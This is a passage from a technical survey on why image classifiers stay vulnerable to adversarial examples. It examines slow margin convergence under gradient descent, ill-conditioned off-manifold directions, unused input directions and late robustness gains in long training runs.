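The exponents contain the two leads, w₁ + b₁ at the point +1 and b₂ − w₂ at the point −1. Adding the first two updates shows that the first lead u grows by η·e^(−u) per step, and the second lead follows the same rule. This is the recursion from the one-point linear example, so both leads approach ln(ηt). The quantities w₁ − b₁ and w₂ + b₂ stay constant because each neuron's weight and bias move by equal amounts.

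The boundary is the point where the two neurons' outputs are equal:

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂)

If one lead starts out smaller, it has the larger gradient and catches up. As the difference between the leads vanishes, the numerator b₂ − b₁ approaches a constant, half the starting value of w₁ − b₁ + w₂ + b₂. The boundary approaches the midpoint only because the denominator keeps growing, which it does slowly, like ln(ηt).

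By the resulting theorem, the gap between the current margin and the best one is Θ(1/ln t), so it eventually lies between two constant multiples of 1/ln t. This holds for any fixed step size up to 0.5 and almost every start with a loss below 0.5. The main exceptions are starts for which the constant offset is exactly zero, and a random start from any continuous distribution has zero probability of being one. Smorodinsky and colleagues believe the theorem gives the first explicit lower bound on the rate for a non-linear model.

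### The margin can fall while the loss falls

Suppose the numerator settles at 1 and the step size η is 0.05. Ignoring constants, the loss after t steps is about 1/(ηt) and the gap is about 1/ln(ηt). After 10⁶ steps, the loss is near 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the gap is near 0.09. Reducing the gap to 0.01 requires ln(ηt) = 100, or about 5 × 10⁴⁴ steps.

One start with this numerator is w₁ = 2.5, w₂ = −0.5 and both biases zero. Keeping the constants gives the following run:

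| Steps | Loss | Parameter margin (maximum 1) | Boundary x* | Input margin (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.032 | 0.84 | 0.168 | 0.83 |
| 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.92 |
| 10¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.997 | 0.038 | 0.96 |

The input margin starts out optimal, because with zero biases both neurons switch on at the midpoint. Over the first 500 steps the loss falls tenfold and the parameter margin more than quadruples, but the input margin drops by 17%. The point at −1 begins with the smaller lead, so gradient descent raises the second neuron's bias faster than the first's, which moves the boundary to the right. Gradient descent then takes a million steps to recover about half of the lost margin.

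The table also shows why the parameter margin is a poor guide to the input margin. After a million steps, the parameter margin is within 1.4% of its maximum, while the input margin is still 8% below its own. In this model, the parameter margin's shortfall shrinks like 1/(ln t)², so that margin appears to have converged much sooner.

In practice, with single-precision numbers, the weights would stop changing before the gap closed. Once each lead reached about 11.6, each update would be smaller than the rounding error. This would happen after roughly two million steps, with the gap still near 0.077.

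### How much fragility can the gap explain?

A rate of 1/ln t is compatible with a negligible gap at every practical training length. Smorodinsky and colleagues address this with a finite-time theorem. It assumes zero biases, w₁ between 2.7 and 3, w₂ between −0.5 and 0, and a step size of at most 0.3. Then, for every t ≥ 7/η,

x* ≥ 1/(25 + 5 ln(1 + 4ηt))

At t = 7/η the right-hand side is about 0.024, and it falls from there, so the theorem allows the margin to be 97.6% of its optimum almost as soon as training begins. The bound is loose, since a start in the middle of the permitted range has an actual gap of about 0.18 at that time, but even that margin is 82% of the best possible.

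The permitted starts are also rare. He initialisation, a standard scheme, here draws each weight from a normal distribution with variance 2 and sets the biases to zero. The paper correctly states that such a start meets the theorem's conditions with a constant probability, but that probability is only about 0.15%.

Their simulation gives a better idea of typical behaviour. They ran gradient descent from 10,000 random starts with He initialisation and a step size of 0.05. Of these, 2,368 reached a small loss, close to the quarter of starts in which both weights have the right sign. They stopped each successful run when the numerator had almost settled, usually within a few hundred thousand steps. The simulation therefore confirms that the numerator settles and how large it is, but doesn't follow the margin through the long logarithmic phase.

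About 10% of the successful runs had a numerator above 1, which matches the paper's formula for the numerator's distribution. The same formula gives a median of about 0.38, so the gap after a million steps is at most about 0.035 for a typical successful run. The worked example above, with a numerator of 1, is one of the worse cases.

Zero starting biases also limit how bad the margin can get. The numerator never exceeds half the difference between the sizes of the two starting weights, and the denominator never falls below the sum of those sizes. The boundary therefore stays less than halfway from the midpoint to either training point. To change an answer, an attacker must move a training point by more than 0.5, a quarter of the distance between the two classes. Adversarial changes to images are too slight for a person to notice, so this model with a standard start doesn't reproduce them.

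The margin can converge much more slowly from a lopsided start. With w₁ = 52.5, b₁ = −47.5, w₂ = −2.55 and b₂ = 2.45, both leads are 5 and the loss is 0.0067, but the first neuron switches on only just before +1, so the boundary is at 0.907 and the margin is 0.093. After a million steps at η = 0.05, the loss is 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the margin has risen only to 0.18. Reaching 0.9 would take more than 10¹⁹⁶ steps.

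This run does look like the "illusion of convergence". The theorem covers both this run and the mild cases, which differ only in the size of the offset that training has to outgrow. Standard initialisation doesn't produce an offset this large in the two-neuron model. Slow convergence could explain fragile image classifiers only if something else created a large offset, such as the structure of the data or the early phase of training.

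### Would a larger network be any faster?

Smorodinsky and colleagues think it "highly improbable" that convergence speeds up in larger networks, because the same slow dynamics can easily arise in a small part of one. There is some support for this view. With a fixed step size, the leads grow like ln t in any homogeneous network that fits its data, whatever its width or depth, so any offset that survives training can fade only logarithmically.

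But the argument assumes that a substantial offset remains, and it may not. Even a linear classifier avoids the slow rate on some data, such as the pair of points (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, −1). In a larger network, the boundary depends on the combined output of all the neurons, so if two of them have a slowly fading imbalance, the others may compensate for it. Showing that they don't would require a new proof, since the existing one is a case analysis of the possible activation patterns of two neurons on two points.

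The two-neuron model is also close to linear in the relevant phase, after specialisation, when each neuron acts as a separate linear classifier with one training point. The theorem shows that ReLU units don't necessarily remove the lag, but the proof doesn't cover networks such as image classifiers, where each neuron responds to many examples.

*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) also studies two ReLU neurons with one-dimensional inputs, but uses data that no single threshold can separate. The weights again converge in direction to a maximum-margin vector, while the part of the weights perpendicular to it converges to a finite value. Unless that value is zero, the error in direction is again a fixed offset divided by the growing length of the weights. This suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on having one neuron per training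 point, although the network is no larger than the previous one.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (2020) analyses two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width. In that limit, the learned classifier solves a convex maximum-margin problem, so training can't end at an inferior solution. Like the KKT theorem, this result describes which classifier training converges to, but not how fast.

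The lag also depends on using a fixed step size. If we divide the step size by the loss, as in the faster linear methods, the two-neuron model with a numerator of 1 and η = 0.05 reaches a gap of 0.01 after about 2,000 steps, compared with 5 × 10⁴⁴ for ordinary gradient descent. These larger steps can't switch off a ReLU unit in this model after specialisation, because every update raises each neuron's output at its own training point. In a larger network, a step that helps one example can reduce a neuron's output on another, so larger steps could switch a unit off.

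## Which directions are learned last, and why does that leave a classifier fragile?

Haldar and colleagues argue that gradient descent is slowest to learn the directions in which the data vary least, and that a classifier stays fragile until it has learned them. Gradient descent does learn small-scale features slowly, although their proofs don't quite establish this. The link to fragility is weaker, because in their linear model, learning the slow directions protects a few examples near the overlap between the classes but can leave most of the others closer to the decision boundary.

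### Birds, insects and an overlap

Their example is a classifier that tells birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and is enough to classify most cases, because most birds have much longer wings than insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak distinguishes them in every case but contributes little to the overall variation. So wing length is an on-manifold feature and the beak is an off-manifold one.

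In the mathematical version, each class is spread evenly over a cube of side l in the input's d on-manifold coordinates. The cube for class +1 runs from −k to l − k in every coordinate, and the cube for class −1 runs from −(l − k) to k. The variance within each class is σ∥² = l²/12 per coordinate. In the off-manifold coordinates, the classes occupy smaller cubes that don't touch, with variance σ⊥². A flat boundary can therefore separate the classes, but only by using those coordinates.

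The overlap ν is the amount of probability that the two on-manifold distributions share. Haldar and colleagues give it as (k/l)^d. By their definition it should be (2k/l)^d, because the shared region runs from −k to k and so has side length 2k.

They also trained a neural network on data of this kind. It classified all training and test points correctly from epoch 100 on, but its decision boundary kept changing shape. When the classes did not overlap on-manifold, the boundary was stable.

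### One step size for every direction

The slow learning comes from the curvature of the loss. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights, measures this curvature. For logistic regression it is

H = average of p(1 − p)·x·xᵀ

where p is the predicted probability of one of the two classes. The products in x·xᵀ are large in directions where the inputs are spread widely, so the loss curves sharply there and is nearly flat in directions where the inputs are small.

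A simple quadratic loss, ½(100a² + b²), shows the consequence. A gradient step of size η multiplies a by 1 − 100η and b by 1 − η. If η exceeds 0.02, a grows without limit. With η = 0.01, a reaches its optimum in one step, but b shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 688 steps to shrink a thousandfold, a mismatch known as ill-conditioning.

A classifier learns small features slowly. If one feature is ten times smaller than another, its gradient is ten times smaller and its weight must grow ten times larger to have the same effect on the score, so learning it takes about 100 times longer. Haldar and colleagues' theorem shows the same quadratic slowdown. The on-manifold weights come within δ of their optimum in about ln(1/δ) steps, while the off-manifold weights take about (σ∥/σ⊥)²·ln(1/δ) steps.

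The variance of image data differs greatly between directions. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 98 of the 3,072 principal directions of CIFAR-10 hold 90% of the variance. The average variance along those 98 directions is about 270 times the average along the rest.

### Where the loss appears to settle

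While the off-manifold weights are still near zero, the classifier can't separate birds from insects inside the overlap. Birds and insects with the same wing length produce opposite gradients on the wing weights, which cancel. The best the classifier can do there is assign each class a probability of one half, which gives a loss of ln 2 per example. The total loss can therefore fall at the fast on-manifold rate only until it nears a threshold C of order ν·ln 2, where it levels off because further progress depends on the slow off-manifold weights.

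With k/l = 0.1, d = 2 and a variance ratio σ∥²/σ⊥² of 100, the published formula gives ν = 0.01, so the loss drops quickly to about 0.007 and then falls about 100 times more slowly. Someone watching the loss could easily mistake this slowdown for convergence.

The corrected overlap is 0.04, which raises the threshold to 0.028. A linear classifier can't achieve even that loss, because it can't give a probability of one half throughout the overlap and be confident everywhere else. With balanced classes, its best loss from the two on-manifold coordinates alone is about 0.042. The argument still holds, although these corrections change the height of the plateau.

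If the on-manifold coordinates can't separate the training set, a linear classifier that uses only those coordinates gets at least one example wrong, so its average loss over n examples is at least (ln 2)/n. For MNIST's 60,000 training images, that is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. A linear classifier with a lower loss is already using the off-manifold directions, so any fragility must come from using them too little.

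### Newton's method and K-FAC

Newton's method replaces the single step size with the inverse of the Hessian:

θ → θ − H⁻¹·(gradient)

In the quadratic example, it divides the gradient for a by 100 and the gradient for b by 1, so both reach the optimum in one step. Haldar and colleagues note that a separate step size for each group of weights would also make the two rates equal in their model.

Inverting the full Hessian is impractical for a network. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Hessian has 10¹² entries. Haldar and colleagues use K-FAC, which approximates a related curvature matrix one layer at a time. It represents each layer's block as the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, which for this layer would have a million entries each. They combine K-FAC with Adam and report that measured robustness rises faster than with Adam alone.

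Faster convergence doesn't guarantee convergence to the maximum-margin classifier, however. Starting from zero weights, Newton's method makes the same predictions whether wing length is in metres or millimetres, but the maximum-margin boundary depends on the units because they affect how much each feature contributes to distance. Newton's method therefore can't, in general, converge to the maximum-margin classifier on separable data, where the loss has no finite minimum. It reaches the same solution as gradient descent only when something, such as a limit on the weights, creates a unique finite minimum.

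### Do the proofs show that training must be slow?

Haldar and colleagues state their theorems as lower bounds, meaning that convergence takes at least this many steps. The appendix proves something else. For the off-manifold weights, it shows that

(distance from optimum after T steps)² ≤ (starting distance)²·exp(−T·c_l·σ⊥²/(c_u·σ∥²))

where c_l and c_u are constants from the bounds on the Hessian. This limits how large the error can be, so it shows that the stated number of steps is enough. It doesn't rule out faster convergence.

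A direct argument does show that a small feature learns slowly. The gradient for an off-manifold weight averages the feature's value times the probability given to the wrong class, with a sign for the label. For the logistic loss, that probability is never larger than the example's loss. One step can therefore change the weight by at most

η × (largest absolute value of the feature) × (current loss)

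Suppose l = 1 in the example above, the beak feature lies between 0.05 and 0.15 for birds and between −0.15 and −0.05 for insects, and the step size is 10, at which training is stable. At a loss of 0.042, the beak weight can change by at most 0.063 per step. The best classifier without the beak feature has a weight of about 16 on each wing measurement. If those weights stayed fixed, the beak weight would have to exceed 64 to correct every mistake, which would take over 1,000 steps.

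The upper bound also depends on the bounded region to which the proof confines the weights, where p(1 − p) never falls below the positive constant c_l. If the region allows leads of 20, c_l is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which multiplies the guaranteed number of steps by about 500 million. The guarantee disappears as the bound on the weights grows. This fits the separable theory, where the direction of the weights converges only at a rate of 1/ln t.

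The bound also changes which classifier training converges to. The minimizer of the logistic loss within a bounded region approaches the maximum-margin direction only as the region grows. A tight bound therefore gives a useful convergence rate, but towards a classifier that may not have the largest margin. Loosening the bound brings the classifier closer to the maximum-margin one but makes the rate useless.

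The curvature ratio does not stay at 100 during training. Examples that the classifier already gets right with confidence have p(1 − p) close to zero, so they add almost nothing to the Hessian. Late in training, most of the remaining curvature comes from examples in the overlap, where the wing measurements are small too, so the wing weights also become slow to settle.

### A distinctive beak is easy to learn

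The theorem implies that the time needed to learn the off-manifold direction goes to infinity as σ⊥ goes to zero. But σ⊥² is the variance within each class. Gradient descent learns a feature equal to +1 for every bird and −1 for every insect at once, even though that feature has no variance within either class.

With the same two wing measurements and a step size of 1, the first step from zero gives each wing measurement a weight of 0.2 and the beak a weight of 0.5. The classifier then gets every example right, with an input margin of 0.80 out of a maximum of 1. The theorem doesn't account for this because its bound on the Hessian leaves out the curvature that comes from the gap between the class means.

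The beak direction is learned slowly only if the gap between the classes along it is also small. This off-manifold gap is all that separates the classes in the overlap, so the largest attainable margin is small too. When beak values have magnitudes between 0.05 and 0.15, the maximum-margin classifier gives no weight to wing length and puts the boundary at a beak value of zero. The table compares it with a classifier that weights the two wing measurements equally and gives no weight to the beak.

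| Size of ℓ2 attack | Robust accuracy, wings only | Robust accuracy, maximum margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 100% |
| 0.04 | 96.7% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 94.2% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 91.5% | 0% |

Complete convergence fixes the few examples in the overlap and protects every example against attacks smaller than 0.05. But it makes the classifier much more vulnerable to larger attacks, because a boundary that depends only on the beak doesn't use the large difference in wing length between most birds and most insects. Many small off-manifold features could together provide a wider margin, but their combined signal would also be stronger, so gradient descent would learn it sooner.

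When the linear model's training is incomplete, its fragile examples are mainly those near the overlap, so it can't explain why a standard image classifier has almost no robust accuracy. Haldar and colleagues also prove their results for a two-layer network, but it has no non-linear units such as ReLUs, so its two layers multiply out to a single weight vector and its boundary is still flat. They re-orthogonalise the first layer before each iteration, which makes the training behave much like logistic regression. A ReLU network can bend its boundary close to every example, and the theorems don't cover how that boundary moves during training.

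### Are the late directions the robust ones?

The explanation can hold in real networks only if training learns robust features late, but research on the neural tangent kernel suggests that it learns them early. This kernel describes a very wide network as a linear model with fixed features, and gradient descent learns the features with larger eigenvalues faster. Tsilivis (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, finds that robust features tend to have the largest eigenvalues. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) proves that the kernel features with the largest eigenvalues are the more robust ones.

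This matches the table, where the wide feature gives most examples more protection than the narrow one. Late learning isn't necessarily harmful, though, since a network may still need weak features to classify the difficult examples correctly.

If slow learning of weak features were the main cause of fragility, networks trained with Adam should be more robust than those trained with stochastic gradient descent. Adam enlarges the steps for weights with small gradients, so it should learn those features sooner. But Ma (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, found that networks trained with Adam or RMSProp, a similar method, were far less robust, though their clean performance was nearly the same. Ma attributes the difference to frequencies in natural images that are irrelevant to classification. Altering these frequencies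 doesn't affect how well models generalise, but models trained with adaptive methods are sensitive to the changes.

Ma's result doesn't directly test second-order training, because Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, whereas K-FAC also accounts for interactions between weights. But it is evidence against the general idea that emphasizing weak directions makes a classifier robust.

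Yoshida and Nitanda (2025), in *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?*, suggest why the effect could go either way. They multiply the gradient by the p-th power of the data's covariance matrix. Setting p = 0 gives ordinary gradient descent, and p = −1 cancels the differences in variance, as Newton's method does for squared error. For a single ReLU neuron, they prove that lowering p makes the learned feature more sensitive to low-variance directions, although every p gives the same final loss. A second-order method can therefore reach a different classifier rather than the usual one sooner.

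They then trained two-layer networks on 200 examples with ten inputs and noisy labels. Larger values of p prevented overfitting better when the signal lay in the one high-variance input, and smaller values did when it lay in the one low-variance input. These experiments tested robustness to label noise, not to attacks, but for image classifiers, too, the question is whether low-variance directions contain mostly signal or mostly noise.

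### Does adversarial training work by widening the narrow directions?

Haldar and colleagues use ill-conditioning to explain why adversarial training succeeds where clean training fails. Adversarial training surrounds each example with altered copies inside a ball of radius ε. They argue that the altered data vary even in directions where the original data hardly vary. This raises σ⊥ relative to σ∥, so the off-manifold weights are learned faster. They assume that ε is smaller than the margin between the classes.

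The argument fails for the linear classifier that their theorems cover. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the worst change moves each input feature by ε against the sign of its weight. This change is the same for every example of a class, so the attack moves the class means closer together without changing the variance within each class. Adversarial training has a simpler advantage here. Charles and colleagues proved that its loss can be small only if the examples are far from the boundary.

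In a deep network, the worst change differs from one example to the next, so attacks could spread the data out as Haldar and colleagues suggest. Experiments with different optimisers are inconclusive. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a small residual network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Its best robust accuracy was 45.8% with stochastic gradient descent, 43.9% with Muon and 39.6% with AdamW, a version of Adam. Muon makes its updates nearly equal in size across the directions of a weight matrix, yet it did not beat stochastic gradient descent. Perhaps adversarial training had already removed the ill-conditioning, or ill-conditioning was never the main obstacle.

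### Directions that the data never use

The training data don't vary at all in some directions, such as those of pixels that are black in every training image. For a network's first layer, the gradient of each neuron's weights is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so it has no component in a direction where every input is zero. Without weight decay, the random starting weights in that direction never change during training. They don't affect the network's output on the training images, but an attacker can exploit them by changing the pixels that were always black.

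Melamed and colleagues prove that these leftover weights can make a network fragile. They study two-layer ReLU networks in which only the first layer learns and the data lie in a linear subspace. With standard random starting weights, the output's gradient in the unused directions very probably has a length of at least

√(share of neurons active × share of directions unused / 2)

If both shares are one half, this is about 0.35. It doesn't shrink no matter how long training continues, if the share of active neurons stays the same.

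Melamed and colleagues also construct a small change that flips the classifier's answer, since a large gradient alone doesn't prove that one exists. The same direction works for every input in the subspace, and the length required is at most a constant times the network's output. Inputs typically have length √D, where D is their dimension, so for large D the change is tiny relative to the input.

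The constant is 64 if half the directions are unused and a quarter of the neurons are both active and able to push the output the wrong way. With an output of 5, the guaranteed length is then 320, which is less than √D only if D exceeds about 100,000. The theorem also requires more than 32 times as many unused directions as neurons, so the evidence for ordinary image sizes has to come from experiments.

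Charles and colleagues' one-point example of slow margin growth is the simplest case of this problem, since its leftover weight matters less only because the other weight grows. In a network, too, the change needed in the unused directions grows roughly in proportion to the output, and therefore only logarithmically with training time.

At a KKT point, the first-layer weights are sums of training inputs, so they have no component in directions the training data doesn't use. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, therefore attribute this kind of fragility to finite training and large starting weights. The paper describes the weights left in unused directions as converging to zero, but they do so only relative to the length of the whole weight vector.

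Starting with smaller weights removes most of the problem without waiting for the weights in the used directions to grow. Melamed and colleagues prove that the gradient in the unused directions is proportional to the scale of the starting weights. For images with 784 pixels, dividing the standard scale by about 40 brings the gradient below 1/√784, or 0.036. Flipping an output of ordinary size then takes a change comparable to the length of the image vector.

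Weight decay has the same effect more gradually. It multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is the decay strength, and no gradient from the data opposes it. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, reducing them by a factor of 40 takes about 74,000 steps, or 157 passes through MNIST in batches of 128.

To test smaller starting weights, Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on MNIST images reduced to 32 principal directions, and on random points from a 28-dimensional sphere placed in 784 dimensions. Reducing the first layer's starting weights made the networks harder to fool with unrestricted attacks and with attacks confined to the unused directions, but had almost no effect on attacks within the data subspace.

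The earlier paper by Haldar and colleagues found that smaller starting weights and weight decay helped only slightly in its simulations. Its data differ in that each cluster of points has a small random shift in the extra dimensions. The network can use those shifts to identify the cluster, so it learns weights in the extra dimensions that neither remedy removes.

Haldar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which reducing the dimension of the data with principal component analysis did not make classifiers as robust as expected. Deleting unused directions should have been enough if they were the whole problem, so this result led the researchers to look at directions in which the data varies a little instead of not at all.

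## Does robustness rise when ordinary training runs on for long?

In four sets of experiments on image classifiers, measured robustness to attacks rose when clean training continued long after the network had fitted its training set. The reported gains range from slight to very large. In two of the studies, they disappeared when the networks included batch normalisation, a standard component of image classifiers.

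### What a late rise can reveal

Researchers check whether training has finished by attacking the classifier at intervals during the run. If robust accuracy is still rising after clean accuracy and loss have levelled off, the classifier is still changing in a way that isn't visible in the training log. The decision boundary must have moved away from some examples, unless the attack has stopped working, which needs a separate check.

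Robust accuracy can stay flat while robustness rises. If every example's margin triples from 0.2ε to 0.6ε, robust accuracy at ε is 0% before and after, because every margin is still smaller than ε. Researchers can detect such a change by attacking the classifier at several values of ε, or by estimating each example's distance to the boundary.

### A loss of 10⁻⁸⁸² on MNIST

Lyu and Li took the loss far lower than ordinary training does. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST using stochastic gradient descent with batches of 100 images. Their theorem requires a homogeneous network, so they removed all biases except those in the first layer. For comparison, they also trained a version with all its biases.

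With a fixed learning rate of 0.01, both networks fitted the training set after about 100 epochs, or passes through the data. The parameter margin kept rising afterwards, but slowly, and had reached only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 epochs. (For these networks, Lyu and Li divide the smallest lead by the product of the layers' weight lengths.)

They then tied the learning rate to the loss:

η = α / (average loss in the previous epoch)

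They multiplied α by about 1.15 whenever an epoch lowered the loss, and otherwise divided it by about 1.07 and tried again. This is the same idea as the loss-scaled steps that speed up linear classifiers. The networks fitted the training set after about 20 epochs, and the parameter margin reached 1.2 × 10⁻³ after 10,000 epochs, nearly seven times the margin with a fixed rate.

Losses this small create a numerical problem. Standard 64-bit arithmetic can't represent a positive number much below 10⁻³²³, so a normal program would round the loss to zero and stop learning. Lyu and Li stored the logarithm of the loss instead, and computed gradients of the ratio between the current loss and the previous epoch's loss. When every lead in a batch exceeded 30, they also replaced ln(1 + z) with z, which is almost exact for tiny z. Each example's contribution to the ratio then becomes a single exponential:

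e^(−lead − ln(previous loss))

The two large numbers in the exponent nearly cancel, so the result has an ordinary size. A gradient step of size α on this ratio equals a step of size α/(previous loss) on the loss itself. Since α stayed between 10⁻⁹ and 1, the calculation used only numbers within the normal range.

Lyu and Li measured the robustness of the network without later biases at five points in the run:

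| Epoch | Training loss | Parameter margin | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 99.1% |

The experiments used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the shortest Euclidean change that produces a wrong answer. It minimizes the length of the change plus a penalty based on the gap between logits, and sets the penalty's strength by binary search. Like DeepFool, it gives an upper bound on the true distance to the boundary.

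On training images, each later network was more robust than the one before to changes shorter than about 0.3. Against longer changes, the network from epoch 10,000 was sometimes no more robust than those from epochs 75 to 935, though it was always clearly more robust than the one from epoch 38. On test images, all five networks were almost equally robust to changes shorter than 0.2. Above that length, robustness rose from epoch 38 to epoch 935, and the network from epoch 10,000 was clearly more robust than the one from epoch 38. Changing the attack's settings did not alter the pattern.

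So a network with a loss of 10⁻¹⁰, which any training log would print as zero, could still become more robust. But most of the improvement had come by epoch 935. Over the remaining 9,000 epochs, the parameter margin grew by another factor of 2.6, while robustness increased little. Lyu and Li suggest that the Lipschitz constant, which links the parameter margin to the input margin, was also changing.

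The implications for training at a fixed learning rate are less clear. By Lyu and Li's convergence rate, reaching a loss of 10⁻¹²⁰ with a fixed learning rate would take around 10¹¹⁶ steps, ignoring constants. But a fixed-rate run may not need so small a loss, since theirs ended with a larger parameter margin than the scheduled run had at a loss of 10⁻²⁰. They report attacks only on the scheduled run. On CIFAR-10, they tracked a larger network's parameter margin but not its robustness. The margin rose there too, with both fixed and scheduled learning rates.

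### Neural collapse and the distance to the boundary

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) used training schedules much closer to normal practice in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on each of seven image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum and weight decay for 350 epochs, or 300 on ImageNet, and cut the learning rate tenfold twice. They studied the "terminal phase", the part of training after the network has stopped making errors on the training set.

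Papyan and colleagues found that a classifier's last layer becomes very orderly when training runs on for long. This layer takes a list of numbers, called features, that the earlier layers compute from the image. The features of all the training images in a class converge to a single point. The points for different classes end up equally far from their shared center and as far apart in angle as possible, which for ten classes means about 96° between any two. The network then picks the class whose point is nearest. They named this pattern neural collapse and argued that it should make classifiers more stable under noise and attack.

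To test this, Papyan and colleagues ran DeepFool on 100 test images for each of the 21 networks. They divided the length of the change DeepFool found by the length of the image, and averaged the result. Between the first epoch with no training errors and the last epoch, this ratio rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452. They reported that most of the total improvement in robustness came during this terminal phase.

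The gains were uneven, so the mean is well above the median. Eleven of the 21 networks gained at most 0.0252, so the other ten gained at least 0.49 on average, or about half the norm of the image itself. The median better represents a typical network. On CIFAR-10, a gain of 0.0252 would correspond to a Euclidean distance of roughly 0.35 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, compared with RobustBench's ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

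These runs are a weaker test of the diagnostic because clean accuracy was not quite flat. It rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points during the terminal phase, although it fell for three networks. Learning-rate cuts and weight decay may also have contributed to the gains, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra steps.

The argument from neural collapse to robustness also has a gap. Neural collapse separates the classes in feature space, but an attacker changes the input, and a small change to the input can move the features a long way. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found such shifts in VGG and ResNet-18 networks trained for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The networks showed neural collapse on clean training images, but on CIFAR-10 a ten-step PGD attack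 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 reduced their accuracy to about 0%.

The attack also destroyed the orderly arrangement of features, which random noise of similar size barely disturbed. An attacked image's features typically jumped from the point for the correct class to near the point for a wrong one. When Su and colleagues set the attack to turn each class into the next one on the list, it succeeded every time.

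The paper's other results suggest that neural collapse and robustness are largely unrelated. Standard adversarial training produced collapse on both clean and attacked training images, but TRADES, another robust training method, produced robust networks without it. In the ordinary networks, the attack mainly disrupted the later layers. A simple classifier that picked the nearest class average using only an early layer's features got about 40% of the attacked images right. However, the attack had targeted the whole network, so this figure doesn't show that the early layers would withstand an attack designed for them.

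Su and colleagues show that the classifiers remain fragile by the usual standard, but this doesn't rule out the typical growth in margin that Papyan and colleagues reported. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10, so a boundary could move 0.35 farther from the images and such a change could still push every image across it.

### Robust accuracy of 80% without adversarial training

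Haldar and colleagues report by far the largest gains against strong attacks, in experiments testing their theory of slow off-manifold learning. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, they used a small network with two convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 100 units. They trained it for 1,000 epochs, with Adam alone or with Adam and K-FAC, the approximate second-order method. For CIFAR-10, they trained a larger network with four convolutional layers for 4,000 epochs, using Adam without K-FAC because they had only one GPU.

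On MNIST and FashionMNIST, the training loss was close to zero after about ten epochs, and clean test accuracy stayed near 100% and 95% for most of the run. Haldar and colleagues attacked the networks with PGD after every epoch, using test images. Robust accuracy kept rising at every ε they tried, with either optimiser. The highest figures were:

| Data | Optimiser | Epochs | ℓ∞ limit | Robust accuracy |
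|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adam with K-FAC | 1,000 | 0.3 | about 80% |
| FashionMNIST | Adam with K-FAC | 1,000 | 0.3 | about 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adam | 4,000 | 8/255 | about 60% |

Researchers normally expect clean training to give almost no robustness at these limits. Haldar and colleagues cite earlier robust accuracies of 3.5% for a clean-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3 and 0% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their own CIFAR-10 result exceeds even the 47% that they cite for an adversarially trained network.

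The limit of 0.3 per pixel on MNIST allows much larger changes than the Euclidean distance of 0.3 in Lyu and Li's tests. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a Euclidean length of 8.4, 28 times as much. Lyu and Li found modest differences between networks over short distances, whereas Haldar and colleagues report that most MNIST test images withstand an attack that can shift every pixel by nearly a third of its range.

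Their attack took steps of 2/255, with just enough steps to reach the limit ε if they all went in the same direction. That meant 38 steps for ε = 0.3 and four for ε = 8/255, each time from a single starting point.

K-FAC made robustness rise much faster per epoch, as the theory predicts. The advantage is smaller in computing time, because a 1,000-epoch run took 3.5 hours with K-FAC and two hours without it. The experiments don't test the proposed mechanism directly, because they measure robust accuracy rather than how far the network has learned the low-variance directions. Another process that makes attacks fail late in training could produce the same curves.

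The gains are surprisingly fast given the theory for linear classifiers. If the margin's shortfall shrank like 1/ln t, going from ten epochs to 1,000 would reduce it by only 33% to 40% at ordinary batch sizes. Adam can converge faster than gradient descent, and a modest change in margins can produce a large change in robust accuracy if many images lie just inside the limit. Still, logarithmic convergence alone wouldn't lead us to expect a rise to 80%.

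### Delayed robustness and region migration

*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) reports similar late gains. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does well on test data only much later. The paper found that robustness can be delayed in the same way even when clean test accuracy isn't, and named this delayed robustness.

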